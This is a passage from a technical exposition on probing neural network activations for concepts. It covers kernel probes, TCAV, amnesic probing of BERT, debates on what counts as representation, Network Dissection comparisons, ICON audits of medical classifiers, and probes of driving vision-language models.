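A weighted sum can pick out any one animal. For example, channel 1 plus channel 2 is 2 for the tiger and at most 0 for the others. But the four animals form the alternately labelled square described earlier, so no straight line separates the striped ones from the plain ones.

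Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the line with a region, which can consist of several separate clusters. They start from a kernel, a function κ(h, h′) that is large when two sets of activations are close together and small when they are far apart. The density of a concept at h is then

ρ(h) = average κ to images with the concept − average κ to images without it

If κ = exp(−d²/4) in the example, where d is the distance between two points, then at the tiger's position κ is 1 for the tiger, 0.14 for the zebra, and 0.37 for both the lion and the cow. The density there is (1 + 0.14)/2 − 0.37 = 0.20, so the tiger falls in the striped region. The density is also 0.20 at the zebra's position, and −0.20 at the lion's and the cow's. In practice, Crabbé and van der Schaar use a support-vector machine with a kernel of this kind, which gives a similar curved boundary without comparing each new image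 with every training image.

They tested the method on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and the bird photographs, using 200 examples with each concept and 200 without it. The curved boundaries were substantially more accurate than linear ones, especially in the deepest layers. They attribute the larger advantage there to the fact that those layers are smaller, so the number of dimensions no longer far exceeds the number of examples.

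This suggests that some linear probes score low because of the shape of the representation, not because the concept is missing. But a curved boundary also makes it easier for the probe to learn the task itself. In the four-animal layer, the activations encode only the species, and the kernel probe succeeds by grouping two species together. It could group tigers with cows just as well if that pair had a name, though a straight line could do that too.

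The concern also applies to the real experiments, because Crabbé and van der Schaar deliberately chose concepts that follow from the class. A digit's shape largely determines whether it contains a loop. With 400 training images, a flexible probe has about 40 examples of each digit, enough to learn almost any grouping of digits from a layer that separates them. Testing the method on random groups of digits, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task, would show how much of its advantage comes from this ability to learn arbitrary groupings.

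Crabbé and van der Schaar instead used a permutation test, which compares the real score with scores for shuffled labels. Nearly all their probes passed. The exceptions were probes for some bird attributes in two middle layers of Inception-v3, which also did poorly on new images. The researchers take this as a sign that difficult concepts need deeper layers. The test can show that labels and activations are related, but not that the intended concept explains the relation.

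A shortage of labels is easier to detect, because accuracy keeps rising as researchers add training images. In Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' experiments, logistic regression was still improving as the training sets grew to 250 images, so a low score with 50 images is weak evidence about the layer. Small test sets also add uncertainty. With 200 test images, the standard error of an accuracy near 50 per cent is about 3.5 points, so 55 per cent for a single concept could easily be due to chance, although an average over 148 concepts is much more precise.

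Researchers can check whether the probe suits the concept by changing one choice at a time. For example, keeping the positions of activations might help with "left of the tree", while pooling across positions might help with objects that appear in many places. If the same kind of probe, with the same images, succeeds on another layer or network, the labels are probably adequate and the difference probably lies in the activations.

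Even if every probe fails, the layer may still contain the information in a form that none of them can decode. The strongest evidence of absence comes from comparing activations directly. If pairs of images that differ only in the concept produce identical activations in a layer, no probe can tell them apart. Computer-generated images make such pairs possible. Rombach and colleagues' method starts from the activations instead and generates many images that share them. Exact matches are unlikely in practice, so the comparison usually limits how much the concept could change the layer's activations rather than proving that the concept is missing.

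## Whether the network uses what a probe can read

A probe and the network's next layer receive the same activations but can depend on entirely different aspects of them. A concept can therefore be perfectly readable without affecting the output. To test whether the network uses a concept, researchers change the activations and measure the effect on the output.

### A readable colour with no effect

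A hypothetical small network tells squares from triangles in images where every shape is red or blue. Its last hidden layer has two channels, and the output layer adds them up. A positive total means "square" and a negative one means "triangle".

| Image | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Output (channel 1 + channel 2) | Colour probe (channel 1 − channel 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
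| Blue square | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Red triangle | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Blue triangle | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

A probe with the weights (1, −1) reads the colour without error. But changing a red square to a blue one lowers channel 1 by 1 and raises channel 2 by 1, so their sum stays the same. The output layer gives zero weight to the direction that separates red from blue. Looking at one channel at a time would not reveal this, because each channel responds to colour and affects the output.

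Large networks can have many activation directions that do not affect their output. ResNet-50's last layer computes 1,000 class scores from 2,048 activations. The scores can depend on at most 1,000 independent directions, so the activations can change along at least 1,048 others without changing any score. A concept that the network encodes only along these other directions cannot affect its answer.

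A network can also lose a concept gradually over several layers. Rane and colleagues measured how much variance a concept explains in each layer of their skin-lesion networks, after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. In the network trained without the microscope mark, the mark still explained some of the variance in the early convolutional layers, but the network had filtered it out by about four layers before the output. In a second network, trained with the mark on 40 per cent of melanoma pictures, the mark explained a large share of the variance all the way to the output.

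### A small step along the concept vector

The mildest intervention is to move the activations very slightly towards a concept and see whether a class score rises. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, turned this into the TCAV score. Let z be a layer's activations for an image, v the concept vector with length 1, and g(z) the score that the rest of the network computes for one class, before softmax. The sensitivity of the class to the concept is

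S = limit, as ε approaches 0, of [g(z + εv) − g(z)] / ε

A step of size ε changes channel j by εv_j. For a very small step, this changes the class score by εv_j times the partial derivative ∂g/∂z_j, the rate at which the score changes with that channel. Adding up the channels and dividing by ε gives

S = Σ_j v_j · ∂g/∂z_j = ∇g(z) · v

The list of partial derivatives, ∇g, is called the gradient. Software for training networks already computes it, so researchers can find S without taking the step. In the shape network, the gradient of the "square" score is (1, 1). Its dot product with the colour direction (1, −1) is 0, and its dot product with the shape direction (1, 1) is 2, or about 1.4 if the shape direction is scaled to length 1.

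The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which S is positive. If a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. Counting signs makes the score easy to read, but it discards the size of the effect. Colour has no effect on the example network, yet a tiny error in the colour vector can move the TCAV score to either extreme. If a slightly inaccurate probe gives (1, −0.99) instead of (1, −1), S is about 0.01 for every image and the TCAV score is 1. If the probe gives (0.99, −1), S is about −0.01 for every image and the TCAV score is 0.

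Kim and colleagues therefore compute many vectors for each concept, because even a random collection of images will produce one. They keep the same concept images but draw new random images for comparison each time, typically 500 times. They then test whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, roughly what a vector unrelated to the class would get. In the shape network, errors in either direction should be about equally common. The scores would then be a mixture of zeros and ones averaging near 0.5, and colour would correctly fail the test. In GoogLeNet, the test rejected a "dotted" vector that had scored highly for zebras in one of the middle layers.

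A small effect can pass the test. If the 500 scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of their average is 0.1/√500, or about 0.004, so even an average of 0.52 would pass. All 500 vectors also share the same concept images. If most of the horse pictures contain pasture, every vector will partly point towards pasture, and repeating the procedure will only make the wrong answer look more reliable.

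To check the TCAV score against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written across each picture. The networks differed in how often a random word replaced the correct caption. If a network relied on the photograph, it should still do well on images without captions. By this measure, all four recognised cabs mainly from the photograph, and the TCAV score for the photograph was high in all of them. For cucumbers, both the accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the photograph rose as the captions became less reliable. Fifty people also tried to judge from saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, whether the photograph or the caption mattered more. They were right in only 52 per cent of cases, against 50 per cent for guessing. These results are encouraging for TCAV, but a caption and a photograph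 are much easier to tell apart than a horse and its pasture.

### A "dog" direction in ResNet-50

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested whether a concept vector affects the classes it should affect. They counted 117 dog breeds among ResNet-50's 1,000 classes, so a step towards "dog" should favour those classes over the rest. The step raised the probability of dog breeds about 70 per cent of the time, and that of most other classes close to 50 per cent of the time.

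The 70 per cent is a share of cases and doesn't indicate how much the probabilities rose. Unlike the original TCAV score, it is calculated over images of dogs, whichever class is being tested, and uses the probabilities after softmax. These add up to 1, so if a network already gives dog breeds a total probability of 0.99 for a photograph of a poodle, a step towards "dog" can add at most 0.01 to that total, and many breeds can rise only if others fall. This may be one reason the figure is not closer to 100 per cent.

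All probing methods gave similar patterns across the 1,000 classes, apart from a small constant shift. The network's outputs for some related animals, such as primates, also rose, though less when the probes used pooled activations. This suggests that the vectors partly captured something broader than dogs, such as fur or animal faces.

Most layers gave similar results, but several late ones showed no clear rise for dog breeds. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues think the vectors in those layers captured the concept badly, since linear probes generally read concepts better with depth. But the network may also not need a general "dog" direction in its last layers to classify breeds. A TCAV score alone can't show whether the vector is bad or the later layers don't use what it represents.

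Because S describes an infinitely small step, it can also miss a concept that matters. Suppose the next layer computes max(0, z − 5) and z is currently 3. The output is 0 and stays there after a tiny increase in z, so S is zero, but an increase of 4 would raise the output to 2. A positive S means that adding more of the concept would raise the score, but it doesn't show that the concept contributed to the answer the network gave.

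### Removing a concept

Removal tests the contribution more directly, because it makes a large change to information the network already has. If w is a probe's direction, with length 1, projecting it out replaces the activations h with

h′ = h − (w·h)w

The probe's weighted sum w·h′ is then zero for every image. In the shape network, removing the colour direction gives (0.5, 0.5) for both red and blue squares and (−0.5, −0.5) for both red and blue triangles. The colour can't be recovered from these values, but the outputs are still 1 and −1, so the network doesn't use colour after this layer.

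In a larger layer, removing one direction is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the concept along another. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used a procedure called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept.
2. Project the probe's directions out of the activations. A probe for several labels has one direction per label.
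3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until its accuracy on held-out data is within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the network and compare its output with the original.

They applied this to BERT, a language model that learns by predicting hidden words, and removed grammatical properties from its final representation of each word. Only the step that predicts the word remained after that. When BERT could see the word, it predicted it correctly 94 per cent of the time before any removal. The table shows what a probe could read, and how accurate the predictions were after removing either the property or the same number of random directions:

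| Property | Most common label (%) | Probe (%) | Directions removed | Words correct after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
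| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence that a network doesn't always use information a probe can read. Probes detected the boundaries of phrases with well over 80 per cent accuracy, but removing this information made BERT's predictions very slightly better. When the researchers hid the words, as in BERT's training, removing it lowered BERT's accuracy by only about 1 percentage point.

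Parts of speech, however, do seem to matter, because removing information about them did much more damage than removing random directions. The evidence for grammatical relations is weaker, because removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional representation did almost as much damage as removing information about the relations. When words were hidden, both removals left accuracy at 4.7 per cent.

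Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. This finding looks less secure than the result for phrase boundaries, because it rests on only six properties and raw accuracy is inflated for those with a very common label. For instance, always guessing that a word is not a name is right 86 per cent of the time. When the properties are ranked by how much the probe improves on guessing the most common label, the figures in the table give a rank correlation of 0.77 with the loss of accuracy. However, ranking the properties by the number of directions removed gives exactly the same order as ranking them by loss, so the comparison between properties is weak evidence either way.

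BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Elazar and colleagues repeated the removal at each layer, with the words hidden, and found that removing phrase boundaries had the largest effect around the fifth to seventh of its twelve layers. A network can use a concept in its middle layers and leave it readable in later ones, so finding no effect at one layer doesn't show that the network never uses the concept.

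An average can also hide a large effect on a few cases. For hidden words, removing information about a word's broad part of speech reduced accuracy on conjunctions such as "and" from 78 to 4 per cent, but on nouns only from 43 to 34 per cent. In an image classifier, removing information about stripes might ruin accuracy on zebras but hardly change the average over 1,000 classes.

### Why removal can take too much or too little

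Projection removes whatever the probe relies on, including anything that happens to correlate with the concept in the labelled images. Suppose a colour probe for the shape network is trained only on images of red squares and blue triangles. Their activations are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the probe learns the direction (1, 0), which mixes colour with shape.

Removing this direction sets channel 1 to zero. The network then outputs 0 for both red squares and blue triangles, so it can no longer tell them apart. An experimenter who sees classification fail after "removing colour" might conclude that the network relies on colour, when the removal has destroyed information about shape.

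Removing random directions would not expose this mistake, since it would probably do less damage. Elazar and colleagues therefore added a second control, in which they gave the correct labels back to the model as an extra input and retrained the final step. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to account for the damage. For the broad part of speech, accuracy rose from 62 to 97 per cent, above its level before the removal, partly because the extra input and training help even without removal. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 74 per cent, so the removal must have taken other information as well.

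This control can also mislead. In the damaged shape network, channel 2 still equals half the difference between shape and colour, if squares and red count as +1 and triangles and blue as −1. A retrained output layer that receives the colour can compute

shape = 2 × channel 2 + colour

which is right for all four kinds of image. Accuracy would recover completely, although the original network never used colour. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the model may make up for the loss of unrelated properties in this way. Balancing the labelled images is a better safeguard here, because a probe trained on all four combinations would find the direction (1, −1).

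Removal can also leave enough of a concept for the nonlinear steps in a later layer to rebuild it, even if a linear probe fails on the altered activations. When Elazar and colleagues removed the broad part of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers were only about 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than before. If a removal has no effect on the output, researchers should check whether the concept has reappeared in later layers before they conclude that the network doesn't use it.

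These experiments all used text, but the procedure works on any activations, including an image classifier's. The main obstacle is having too few labels. Elazar and colleagues trained on 100,000 words. With 100 images and 2,048 channels, another direction will nearly always separate the training images perfectly, so each new probe may remove a chance pattern instead of the concept.

### Changing the concept along its encoding direction

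Both kinds of test depend on choosing the right direction to change, and the best direction for reading a concept often differs from the one that encodes it. Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore learn one direction for reading each concept and another for encoding it.

Their method finds the pairs without concept labels. It extends the signal-and-noise model described earlier to many concepts at once, so that the activations x at each position of a convolutional layer are

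x = Sα + Dβ + c

The columns of S are the encoding directions of all the concepts, α lists their strengths at that position, Dβ is the noise and c is a constant offset. A set of linear detectors reads the concepts from x. Training encourages each position to belong to only a few concepts, since a small patch of an image usually shows only a few things. The method estimates each detector's encoding direction at the same time. Network Dissection is then used to name the detectors.

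Clustering the activations this way could easily find patterns that don't affect the network's output, so Doumanoglou and colleagues also use the layers above the one they study. They add a term to the training objective that links the point where the detectors are most uncertain about their concepts to the point where the network is most uncertain about the class. This term favours directions that matter for the prediction.

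To test a direction's influence, Doumanoglou and colleagues use RCAV, which Pfau and colleagues introduced in 2020. RCAV shifts the activations along the direction and records the change in a class's probability, then combines the results for all the images into a score between −1 and 1. A score near 0 means the concept has no consistent effect. A direction counts as influential only if its effect differs significantly from that of random directions. This is a stricter comparison than TCAV's reference value of 0.5, since moving far enough in any direction will change a network's output somewhat. RCAV originally moved along the detector's own weights, but Doumanoglou and colleagues use the encoding direction, following Pahde and colleagues.

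The pairs also make it possible to calculate how much a concept contributes at each position of an image. The contribution is how much the class output changes per unit of the concept along the encoding direction, multiplied by the amount of the concept measured there along the reading direction. For a red square in the shape network, the readings for shape and colour are both 1. One unit of shape changes the activations by (0.5, 0.5), which raises the output by 1, so shape contributes 1 × 1 = 1. One unit of colour changes the activations by (0.5, −0.5), which leaves the output unchanged, so colour contributes 0 × 1 = 0.

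On synthetic data, the method recovered the true pairs of directions. In real vision networks, its directions often matched labelled concepts substantially better than those from two standard ways of decomposing activations, principal component analysis and non-negative matrix factorisation. These results make the method a promising way to find concepts that a network uses. They are less useful for estimating what share of all readable concepts a network uses, because the training objective selects directions for their influence.

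The estimated encoding direction can also include a correlated cue, because the model assumes that noise is independent of the concept. If the only images are red squares and blue triangles, the estimated encoding direction for colour will be (1, 0), the same direction the biased probe found. A step along it raises the score for "square", which makes colour look influential. Changing the right amount of information in the right direction is a stronger test than taking a tiny step or deleting everything a probe finds, but it still needs images in which the concept and its usual cues occur separately.

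### Is readable information enough?

Suppose all these tests show that a probe can read colour from a classifier's last hidden layer, and that this colour information has no effect on the classifier's answers about shape. Researchers can still disagree about whether the layer represents colour, because they disagree about what representing something requires.

On the most permissive view, a property is represented if it can be read out. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) quotes a clear statement of this view from neuroscience, in which Kriegeskorte and Kievit call a property explicitly represented if a linear combination of the neurons' activities can read it out. Later stages of the visual system, like later layers of a network, can't add to the information in the input, but they can make it easier to read, and information that a single neuron could read by a weighted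 sum is about as easy to read as possible. Informational theories in philosophy rest on a similar idea. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that such theories explain why probes would be relevant to representation. If representing something means carrying information about it, a probe that finds that information has found at least part of what representation consists of.

On this view, the shape classifier's last layer represents colour, and it makes no difference that the output ignores it.

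Ritchie and colleagues reject what they call the "decoder's dictum", the inference that if information can be decoded from brain activity, the brain represents it. They accept that the information is present when a decoder succeeds, but linear decoders are "informationally greedy", which means they use any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain does. In brain scans, for example, decoders identified the direction of motion with 86 per cent accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65 per cent from V5/MT+, even though V5/MT+ is the area that specialises in motion. Decoders can also miss information that the brain does represent. In one region of the macaque brain, recordings from individual neurons show a strong representation of facial identity, but decoders failed to detect it in brain scans.

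A simulation in *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* stored numbers in binary and decoded them using features of their decimal form. The decoding worked because the two number systems correspond systematically, even though nothing in the simulated system used decimals.

The case for the dictum depends on treating the decoder as a stand-in for neurons whose connections nobody knows. Artificial networks don't need a stand-in, since researchers can inspect the weights of the next layer. In the shape classifier, only the output layer takes input from the last hidden layer, and it does not use colour. This removes much of the reason to take linear readability as evidence of use.

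A defender of the permissive view can reply that representation concerns what a layer makes available. Someone could replace the output layer with one that names colours without changing the layers below, and engineers often reuse trained networks this way. But this reply makes representation very common. Linear probes could read colour perfectly from Hermann and Lampinen's untrained networks, so on this view a network with random weights represents colour as well as a trained one does.

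### Does the network have to use it?

Ritchie and colleagues define a representation more narrowly, as an internal state that carries information and has a role in the system because of that information. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets similar criteria for language models. A pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about that property and the model uses the information to perform its task. Harding proposes probes as part of the evidence for whether a pattern meets these criteria.

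By this standard, the shape classifier's last layer doesn't represent colour. An earlier layer might, if the network uses differences in colour to find the edges of a shape. Removing colour from that layer would then make the network worse at telling squares from triangles, even though removing it from the last layer changes nothing. Whether the network represents colour can therefore depend on which layer is tested.

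A correlation between a probe's success and a network's behaviour doesn't establish that the network uses what the probe reads. Ritchie and colleagues discuss an experiment in which decoders could read the category of a shape from two parts of the human visual system. Decoding differed between correct and incorrect trials in only one of them, the lateral occipital cortex. This is some evidence that people's answers depend on that area. But information can correlate with behaviour without causing it, for instance if it also correlates with whatever the brain does use. Ritchie and colleagues recommend combining decoding with a psychological model of how people make decisions. In some studies, people responded faster when the brain activity for an object was further from the decoder's boundary, as such a model predicts. In an artificial network, changing the activations is usually easier and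 more convincing.

The strongest objection to requiring use is that it makes representation depend on things outside the layer. If someone adds a second output that names colours, the last hidden layer then counts as representing colour, although its activations are unchanged. *Representation in large language models* (2025) raises a related concern about Harding's criteria, which define use relative to a particular task. It accepts this for Harding's practical purposes but not for a general account of representation. A defender can reply that the whole system has changed, and that a state's role always depends on what it is connected to. The disagreement is partly about whether "represents" should describe a layer alone or the layer as part of a particular network.

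### Does it have to be able to get it wrong?

The most demanding view adds that a representation must be capable of error. According to *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025), information, meaning what one can learn from an object's causal history, is always true, but a representation may be false. A rock's warmth and a thermometer's reading both carry information about the surrounding temperature. The natural way to tell them apart is that only the thermometer has the function of showing the temperature, so only it can be wrong. Harding's third criterion is that misrepresentation must be possible. If representing something correctly helps to explain why a system succeeds, misrepresenting it should help to explain why the system fails.

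Suppose the shape classifier receives a photograph of a red square under strong blue light, and its activations are (0, 1), the same as for a blue square. The probe outputs "blue". A person who relied on the probe would be wrong about the paint, but the network would have made no mistake, because it still outputs "square". On this view, colour in the shape classifier is like the warmth of the rock.

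Shape is different. If something hides one corner of a red square and the activations become (0, −1), as for a red triangle, the network outputs "triangle" because the activations represent the wrong shape. Researchers can test this explanation by showing the network an unobstructed red square and changing the activations from (1, 0) to (0, −1). If the output changes to "triangle", it follows the activations even when they don't match the image.

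*Representation in large language models* accepts much of Harding's account but rejects the third criterion. It argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone, so deciding whether something is a representation does not require showing that it can misrepresent. For example, when shown a square, the shape network could answer "triangle" because its output layer is badly trained, even though the hidden layer has the shape right. It could also answer "square" when the hidden layer has the shape wrong, if a second error cancels the first. A supporter of the third criterion can accept that success and failure also depend on the later steps but still insist that, without the possibility of error, the activations are only correlated with the images, which is all the probe for colour had found.

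## Comparing and auditing networks by their decodable concepts

Researchers also use concept scores to judge whole networks. They rank architectures by how many concepts their channels match, and they audit medical classifiers for shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease. Each use depends on an assumption that the scores alone can't support. Comparing two networks is also difficult because their layers differ in size and resolution.

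### Counting labelled channels

Zhou and colleagues compared 27 networks by Network Dissection's count of unique detectors, the number of different concepts that a layer's channels match. Fifteen were trained with labels on ImageNet's objects, on scenes from the Places collection, or on both, and they covered five architectures (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161). Eleven were self-supervised versions of AlexNet, trained on tasks that need no human labels, such as colouring greyscale photographs. The last was an AlexNet with random weights.

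In the original study, Bau and colleagues found the most unique detectors in ResNet, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Training on Places produced more of them than training on ImageNet. Self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors.

Bau and colleagues also varied how they trained AlexNet. Starting from different random weights made little difference to the number of concept detectors. Training without dropout produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's activations during training, considerably reduced the number of detectors. They suggested that training can rotate the activations more easily with batch normalisation, so that concepts no longer line up with single channels.

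The rotation test showed that the detector count measures how well concepts align with single channels, not how much information the network carries about them. A linear probe may therefore still decode every concept from a network with few detectors. The count is a reasonable way to rank networks by how interpretable their channels are, but not by how much they have learned about concepts.

Even as a measure of alignment, the count favours networks with wide layers, because a wider layer has more chances to match each concept. Suppose every channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching "lamp", whatever the network. A layer with 256 channels would then have a 23 per cent chance of containing a lamp detector, and one with 2,048 channels would have an 87 per cent chance. Bau and colleagues did find more detectors when they widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer, although the network's accuracy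 hardly changed. Zhou and colleagues describe the IoU score as comparable across networks, which is true in one respect, because the activation threshold adapts to each channel and so larger activations bring no advantage.

The list of concepts can also favour a network. Many of Broden's images and labels come from ADE20k, a collection of scenes, which may help networks trained on Places. Counts for each category are also more informative than a single total, which doesn't show what the channels detect. In the AlexNet layers that people evaluated, 57 of conv1's 96 channels were interpretable, 36 of them as colours. At conv5, 194 of 256 were interpretable, 114 of them as objects and only 12 as colours.

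### Comparing networks through distances between concepts

A network may have few detectors because it spreads each concept over many channels, or because the concepts are hard to read from the layer at all. Net2Vec can distinguish these cases because it learns a combination of channels for each concept, and Fong and Vedaldi used it to compare supervised with self-supervised networks. If a self-supervised network has few object detectors but its learned combinations outline objects well, the information about objects is distributed across channels. If the combinations also perform poorly, misalignment between concepts and individual channels does not fully explain the low count.

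Concept vectors from two networks can't be compared directly. A "dog" vector from AlexNet's conv5 has 256 entries, while one from another network may have 1,024, and even if the lengths match, channel 12 in one network doesn't correspond to channel 12 in the other. Fong and Vedaldi therefore compared the distances between concepts within each network. For example, if "dog" has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with "cat" and 0.1 with "car" in one network, and 0.5 and 0.2 in another, then both networks represent dogs as more like cats than cars.

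The same procedure works for anything that assigns distances to pairs of concepts. Fong and Vedaldi extended it to WordNet and word vectors. A strong match would suggest that a network trained only on images groups concepts much as language does.

Such a match is hard to attribute to the network, however, because the images can also produce it. Concepts that appear together in photographs tend to get similar vectors in a detection task, and they also tend to appear together in text. When two networks are probed with the same Broden images, the concepts co-occur in the same way for both, so the distances between concept vectors can agree even if the networks learned little in common. Repeating the comparison with an untrained network would show how much agreement comes from the images and labels alone.

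### Auditing several concepts together

An ordinary probe tests one concept at a time and can't separate correlated ones. ICON decomposition, the method of Rane and colleagues, instead divides a layer's variance among all the labelled concepts at once. It treats the outcome, such as the diagnosis, as one more concept. The steps are:

1. Rescale every label and every activation to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
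2. Find the weighted sum of labels and the weighted sum of activations that vary together most strongly. Subtract this pair from the data and repeat until new pairs add almost nothing.
3. Within each pair, predict the sum of activations from the labels, adding one label at a time in order of weight, and credit each label with the extra variance it explains.
4. Add up each label's credit over all the pairs and divide by the layer's total variance.

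The remainder is the unexplained share. It includes concepts that nobody labelled and concepts that the layer encodes nonlinearly, and the method can't separate the two.

Suppose a network's output depends only on a patient's sex, and sex has a 0.6 correlation with income. On its own, income explains 36 per cent (0.6²) of the output's variance. ICON adds sex first, and sex explains all of the variance, so ICON attributes none of it to income.

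Rane and colleagues tested ICON on 90 networks trained with simulated images. Only 15 of 100 concepts affected the images. The error measures disagreement with the concepts' true importances, from 0 for perfect agreement to 1. ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22 in the last two hidden layers, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. At the output, one alternative did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15.

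The skin-cancer experiment used ten networks, trained with the artificial microscope mark on between 0 and 90 per cent of the melanoma pictures and audited with the same images. The mark's share of the explained variance at the output rose from about 0 to 43 per cent. Accuracy depended on the mark much less. Removing it from the test images lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points for the network trained with the most marked pictures. ICON ranked the networks sensibly, but a concept's share of the explained variance doesn't measure how much of a network's performance depends on it.

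The more realistic tests used brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, with 30 concepts. One network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. ICON attributed about 40 per cent of the variance in the network's output to sex, and almost none to drinking once sex was accounted for. When Rane and colleagues trained a new network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3 per cent. A second architecture gave a similar result, with 46 per cent of the variance attributed to sex. This suggests that the reliance on sex comes from the data and not from one network's design.

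Another network predicted people's age from their scans with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed 77 per cent of the output's variance to age and less than 1 per cent to the other concepts together, leaving 22 per cent unexplained. Linear probes gave high scores to several other concepts, with employment status ranking first after age. Rane and colleagues checked six concepts by testing the network on groups in which the concept no longer correlated with age. The error did not change significantly for any of them, and the largest average change was 0.069 years. A more sensitive statistical test found that the output depended slightly on the three concepts that ICON had ranked highest after age.

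These checks support the audits, but the method needs a rule for assigning the variance that correlated concepts share, and data can't determine which rule is right. Suppose an output is the equally weighted sum of two standardised concepts with a correlation of 0.6. Whichever concept comes first explains 80 per cent of the variance, leaving 20 per cent for the other, and a tiny difference between their weights determines the order. Rane and colleagues chose this rule to reduce false alarms, but it may also cause an auditor to overlook a real shortcut that correlates with a stronger one.

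A concept's large share of the importance in a hidden layer also doesn't establish that the network uses it. In the simulations, concepts that were visible in the images but irrelevant to the outcome made up 72 to 84 per cent of the true importance two layers before the output, and only 1 to 2 per cent at the output. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following a concept through several layers and confirming any suspicion with a separate test.

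### Finding where a driving model fails

Probes may show which part of a model is responsible for a wrong answer. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, tried this on five small models, one of them in two versions. In these models, which are not classifiers, a vision encoder turns the image into tokens, a projector converts them into a form that a language model can process, and the language model answers a question about the image.

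They used a driving simulator to generate sets of street scenes that differ in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian is present, how many pedestrians there are, which of a truck's indicators is flashing, or which way a bicycle is heading. The object appeared at distances of 5 to 50 metres. For each setting, they trained linear probes on 400 images per class and tested them on 50 per class from a different simulated town, repeating the training ten times.

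From about the middle of the vision encoder onwards, probes detected a nearby pedestrian or traffic barrel almost perfectly. Accuracy was lower at 30 metres and beyond, and this gap first appeared in the encoder. For the flashing indicator, probes on the average of the encoder's tokens did little better than chance, but in the middle of the language model their accuracy suddenly rose to about 90 per cent of the way from chance to perfect.

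Averaging had removed the difference between left and right, which could lead researchers to conclude wrongly that the encoder misses the indicator. When Theodoridis and colleagues averaged the left and right halves of the scene separately, a probe on the encoder of one model, Ovis2.5, reached about 92 per cent accuracy at 5 metres. The choice of pooling can therefore determine which component researchers blame for a failure.

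They then compared the models' answers with probes on the last token of the final layer, the activations that directly determine the first word of the answer. The table gives the percentage correct at 5 metres, where guessing gives 50:

| Model | Indicator: answer | Indicator: probe | Bicycle: answer | Bicycle: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 49.0 | 84.0 |
| InternVL3.5 | 50.0 | 99.9 | 50.0 | 79.0 |
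| Qwen3-VL | 100.0 | 99.9 | 40.0 | 75.0 |
| VST-SFT | 58.0 | 98.1 | 49.0 | 85.5 |
| VST-RL | 81.0 | 99.7 | 38.0 | 87.0 |
| DriveFusionQA | 50.0 | 89.2 | 50.0 | 79.4 |

If both the probe and the answer are wrong, Theodoridis and colleagues call it a perceptual failure. If the probe succeeds but the model answers wrongly, they call it a cognitive failure, because the information is available but the model doesn't connect it to the right word. The clearest example is InternVL3.5 with the truck's indicator. They suggest improving the vision encoder to address perceptual failures, and the training that links images to language to address cognitive ones.

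The diagnosis of cognitive failure is less certain than the gap in the table. The probe learned the task from 800 labelled images, whereas the model had only the question. The probe may also have found a direction that the model never uses for this task. Ovis2.5's accuracy on the indicator fell from 100 to 50 per cent when the researchers left out the instruction to answer in one word and the list of possible answers, and compared the probabilities of "left" and "right". Some failures may therefore have more to do with the prompt than with how the model connects vision to language. Part of the gap may also arise because the vocabulary contains several versions of the same answer, which split the probability among them.

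Theodoridis and colleagues tested whether the directions affect the models' descriptions of an image by adding them to the activations while the models wrote. Adding the directions for the presence of a pedestrian or barrel changed the description as intended in nearly every case where the test was possible. In DriveFusionQA, the direction for the number of pedestrians did so in only 3 of 38 cases, although probes could decode the number well. These rates are somewhat generous, because a case counted as a success if adding the direction at any of several strengths worked.

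The probes also worked fairly well on real photographs, with 82 to 98 per cent accuracy for the presence of pedestrians and 62 to 90 per cent for their number. The second test had only 52 photographs, and no test on real photographs covered indicators or direction of travel.

### How closely a concept's images resemble each other

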